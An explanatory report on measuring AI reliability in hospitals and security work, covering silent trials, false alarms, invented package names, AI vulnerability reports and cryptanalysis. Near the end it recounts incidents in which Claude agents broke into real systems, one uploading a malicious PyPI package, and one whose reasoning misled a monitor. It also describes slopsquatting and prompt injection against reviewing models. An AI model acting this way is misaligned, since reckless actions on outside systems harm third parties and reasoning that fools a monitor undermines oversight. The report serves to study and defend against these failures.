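A hospital can run a silent trial to find out how its own clinicians perform on its own patients, which published results can't show. In a silent trial, the tool runs on real cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Specialists then judge the clinicians' and the tool's answers without knowing which came from the tool.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
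|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 1,860 | 80 |
| Tool wrong | 40 | 20 |

The clinicians' error rate is 5% and the tool's is 3%. By the formula for paired results given earlier, the difference is 2.0 points with a margin of error of about 1.1, so the tool is probably more accurate. But the hospital also needs to grade each error by its likely harm. If 5 of the clinicians' 100 errors and 12 of the tool's 60 could have killed someone, the tool may be more dangerous. With so few potentially fatal errors, that difference could be chance, so the hospital would need a longer trial to find out.

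The specialists should also record the cause of each error. Sixty errors caused by one misread abbreviation may be easy to fix, and they pose a different risk from 60 unrelated errors. For summaries, they should count important omissions as well as false details.

An average over 2,000 cases is a poor measure of accuracy in the groups where a model is most likely to fail. The hospital should add cases involving rare diseases, patients who speak each of the main local languages, and drugs approved after the model's training cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar information using drug documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the hospital could write its own questions from such documents.

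If clinicians will make the final decision, the hospital has to measure how well they do with the tool. In the example, a doctor who always recognised which answer was right would make only 20 errors, and one who always followed the tool would make 60. A doctor who accepted the tool's 40 new mistakes but rejected its 80 corrections would make 140, compared with 100 without the tool. This measurement is necessary because clinicians may follow wrong suggestions, as the radiologists did. The hospital can randomly assign some clinicians or shifts to use the tool, then compare errors, patients' health and time spent checking with and without it.

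Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to EconoTimes, the company hasn't given a start date. The study would test the system on real patients, but it can't show how doctors would act on the system's advice, because they will make their assessments without it.

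Before using the tool, the hospital should decide what error rate would lead it to switch the tool off, and name someone who can do so. It should then keep checking a sample of cases, and repeat the trial when the developer changes the model.

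## Reliability in security work

In security work, opponents look for inputs on which a system fails and deliberately exploit them, whereas most hospital errors are unplanned. Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and one event in 10,000 is part of an attack. A detector raises an alarm for 99% of attacks and for 1% of harmless events.

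| Events per day | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real. If *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that set it off, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 1\%$$

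Catching every attack would barely change this result, because nearly all of the alarms come from harmless events. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Testers can check such a low rate fairly easily, because harmless events are plentiful and about 30,000 of them without an alarm would support it. Measuring *d* is much harder, because testers have few real attacks to work with and the next attacker may use a new method.

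An opponent who chooses the questions can also raise the error rate far above the average. After retrieval, checks and review, the invented service releases about 1,000 answers a day, of which 2.2 are wrong. That rate holds only if people choose their questions without regard to where the service fails. Someone who sends it 1,000 test questions and then repeats only the two or three it got wrong could get a wrong answer nearly every time.

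### Invented package names

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript) and crates.io (Rust). A model that writes code may make up a package name and tell them to install it. If an attacker has registered that name and uploaded malicious code, a programmer who follows the advice installs the malicious code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

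Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of the software packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the best of them did no better than the best model of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

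These models were not the newest when Churilov published the results in November 2026, and they worked without search tools. The questions have been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low.

Invented package names are easy to overcount. For example, Python code loads the package scikit-image under the name skimage, so a program that looks up "skimage" as a package name can mistake correct code for an error. When Churilov corrected for such cases and checked every name against the live registries, the measured rates fell by about a fifth.

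The five models had 104 invented names in common. Those names are less than 5% of the 2,282 different names Churilov found, but they account for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. Checking a package name with a second model is therefore a weak safeguard, and an attacker who registers one of these names can reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that collecting the names costs about $1,160, and registering them is free.

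Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The other registrations were not necessarily attacks, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

### Requests that no code can satisfy

Users may also supply the false name themselves. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 requests, most of which no code could satisfy. Some violated a theorem, such as a request to count the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package or feature that did not exist. A model failed if it wrote code that relied on the false premise, even if it first warned that the request might be impossible.

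| Model size (parameters) | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent software | Nonexistent npm and crates.io packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, probably because textbooks explain the famous ones repeatedly. But hardly anyone writes that a particular package does not exist, so a model can only infer this from the name's absence in its training data. That may not be enough to distinguish a nonexistent package from a real but rare one.

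The models usually caught misspelled package names, failing on 14% of those requests, but they failed on 94% of requests with a plausible, correctly spelled npm name that was fictional. They also failed on 64% of requests phrased as routine documentation work, compared with 43% of requests from someone learning the language. A company that automatically turns work tickets into prompts may therefore see more failures than someone who asks the model a question.

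The 85% is a failure rate on deliberately false requests, so it isn't comparable with the 3.6% to 5.0% above. Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2. In Churilov's, 4.8% of the packages in its output did not exist, although the model's developer may have been switching to a newer version at the time. In the other study, it failed on all 22 requests that named a nonexistent npm or crates.io package. An attacker who gets a false package name into a tutorial or a work ticket can therefore make an otherwise occasional error nearly certain.

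Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample. They tested no closed models, so the newest commercial models may do better. The 17 models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 similar requests that could be met, so refusing more often need not make a model much less useful.

### Looking names up

A registry lists every existing package name, so a program can check a name without knowing anything about the package. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this check while the model is writing. When the model begins an installation command, the program blocks every token that could not lead to a listed name. For example, if the list contained only "numpy" and "numba", the model could continue "num" only into one of those names. This eliminated invented names in installation commands in every test and added at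 most 0.3 seconds per response.

Retrieval is a weaker remedy, because a model can ignore the retrieved text. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite, giving DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B a selection of real package names lowered its rate of invented ones only from 16.1% to 12.2%. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval helped in 18 of 32 combinations of small model and programming language. In the same study, putting made-up names in the prompts raised the rate of invented packages by up to 45 percentage points.

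Checking whether a recommended package exists won't catch a malicious one once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package recommendations from locally run models. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, apparently as lookalikes or poor-quality packages, so a simple lookup would have passed them. The detector relied partly on package descriptions and can be wrong, since one name it flagged belongs to a Mozilla project.

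A model can also recommend a real package that does something else. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, one model recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files, but the package was an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. In other cases, the models wrote ordinary code and falsely claimed that it did what the user had asked. Such claims made up 43% of all failures, mostly on the theoretical requests, and checking a package registry cannot detect them.

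A company can remove most of the remaining risk by allowing only packages it has already reviewed and having a person approve each new one. If the model then invents a package name, developers lose some time but don't install anything.

### Finding flaws in software

Models also search existing code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. *Precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real, and it depends heavily on what counts as real.

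On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by 2 November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include real bugs that a project's maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most severe, so the share confirmed may differ among the rest.

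The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, apply a stricter standard. In November 2026, a scanning service from Anthropic sent them 45 reports of vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the outcome in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
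| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Precision was 91% if any real bug counts, close to the figure on Anthropic's dashboard, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The service had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low in severity, and the curl project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% probably does not apply to reports of more serious flaws. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and a system that automatically applied its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

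Models also tend to overstate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a similar gap. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 62.4%.

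The public submitted so many junk security reports written with AI during 2025 that curl stopped paying for reports in February 2026. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had ended, although almost every report still involved AI. Maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common, and reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025. Figures from 2025 on false reports are therefore a poor guide to current tools.

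Even accurate reports take people's time. By November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. A project with few volunteers can fall behind, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws before the project fixes them.

High precision also doesn't mean that a model finds most of the flaws. Garrity recounts that Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, and the maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, listed 22 issues, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 from all sources. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

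Models have nevertheless found serious flaws in well-tested software. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity.

### Results that anyone can run

In July 2026, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, an experimental method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A team that included Leiden University researchers had designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

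Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a weakness in the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The weakness reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

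The model made mistakes while developing the attack. One of its agents dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another showed that it worked. These mistakes did little harm because the finished attack is a program that people can run. A tester can pick a secret key, run the program on a small version and see whether it recovers the key.

A second result from the same project was much harder to check. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody can carry out the attack, because it would need the encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so people had to check the argument for it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Before finding the attack, the model had refused to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible.

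Successes like these don't show how often the model's proposals fail, because failed attempts are rarely published. When people can test a proposal by running it, the failure rate mainly affects the cost. If one proposal in 20 works and each test costs $100, testing costs about $2,000 per success, and the 19 failures do no other harm.

### Agents that mistook real systems for simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

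Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of the incidents. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said that what they saw was a simulation. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

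The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI that 15 systems installed. Researchers showed single pieces of the evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

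The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most reruns.

These errors occurred under a condition that Anthropic had never tested, an exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which would put the rate at about 1 in 69 million. But when it recreated the condition in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

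Both figures have limitations. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack a real system, so the overall rate greatly underestimates how often it does so when it can. In the recreated exercise, the models correctly believed that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems. Anthropic also ran the original exercises without the safeguards in its released products, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

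### Sorting alerts

Anthropic also had to sort alerts when it searched for further incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Fewer than one in a million of these belonged to the four incidents. A person reading one transcript per minute would have needed about 77 working years to read them all, so Claude reviewed them instead.

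Claude found all four incidents again. This is encouraging, but it shows with 95% confidence only that Claude's catch rate is above about 47%, because a reviewer with that rate would find all four about 5% of the time. An earlier automated search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

At the company with a million events a day, a model could review the detector's 10,098 alarms in the same way. If it keeps 95% of the real ones, the result depends mainly on how many false alarms it dismisses.

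| False alarms dismissed | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 90% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Even the weaker review would cut the analysts' work by almost nine-tenths, but it would miss about five more attacks a day. The company should measure both rates on alarms from its own detector rather than on a random sample of events, because the harmless events that set off a detector tend to resemble attacks and so are harder to dismiss than ordinary ones.

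Prompt injection is also a risk, because an attacker may have written part of what the model reads, such as an email, a file name or a log message. Text can mislead a reviewing model even if nobody planted it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. An operator should therefore have the reviewing model judge the recorded actions first, without the suspect model's explanation of them.

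Analysts also use models to read reports about new threats, but models can misread a report even when they have the right text, as in the *GeopoliticalQA* tests. A program can check that an address or a flaw's identification number in a summary also appears in the report. Checking whether the summary names the right attacker is much harder, so an analyst should read the original passage before acting on such a claim.

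### Which tasks tolerate present error rates

Models are reliable enough for security tasks in which a cheap, independent check comes before any lasting effect.

| Task | Independent check | Effect of an undetected error | Suitable at present error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting packages | List of reviewed packages | Malicious code may run | Yes, if the list is enforced |
| Reporting flaws | Program that reproduces the flaw, then a maintainer | Wasted time | Yes, if reviewers can keep up |
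| Designing attacks on ciphers for research | Running the attack on a test key | Wasted time | Yes |
| Ranking alerts | Analyst who opens them | A delayed response | Yes, if every alert stays available |
| Closing alerts unseen | None | A missed attack | No |
| Certifying that software has no flaws | None, except a proof of a precise property | False confidence | No |
| Acting on outside systems | Rarely one in time | Harm to others, often permanent | No |

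Whether to block events automatically depends on what a mistake costs. In the example, the first detector would stop 99 attacks a day and wrongly block 9,999 harmless events. If each attack would cost $1,000, blocking saves money only if each wrongful block costs less than about $9.90. Asking someone to log in again probably costs less than that, but disconnecting a hospital's server costs far more and could endanger patients.

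An operator should enforce an agent's limits outside the model. In the four incidents, the only barrier between the models and the internet was a misconfigured setting, and the models had been told they had no access, which gave them a reason to disregard what they saw. Before an exercise starts, an ordinary program can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and cancel the run if it succeeds.
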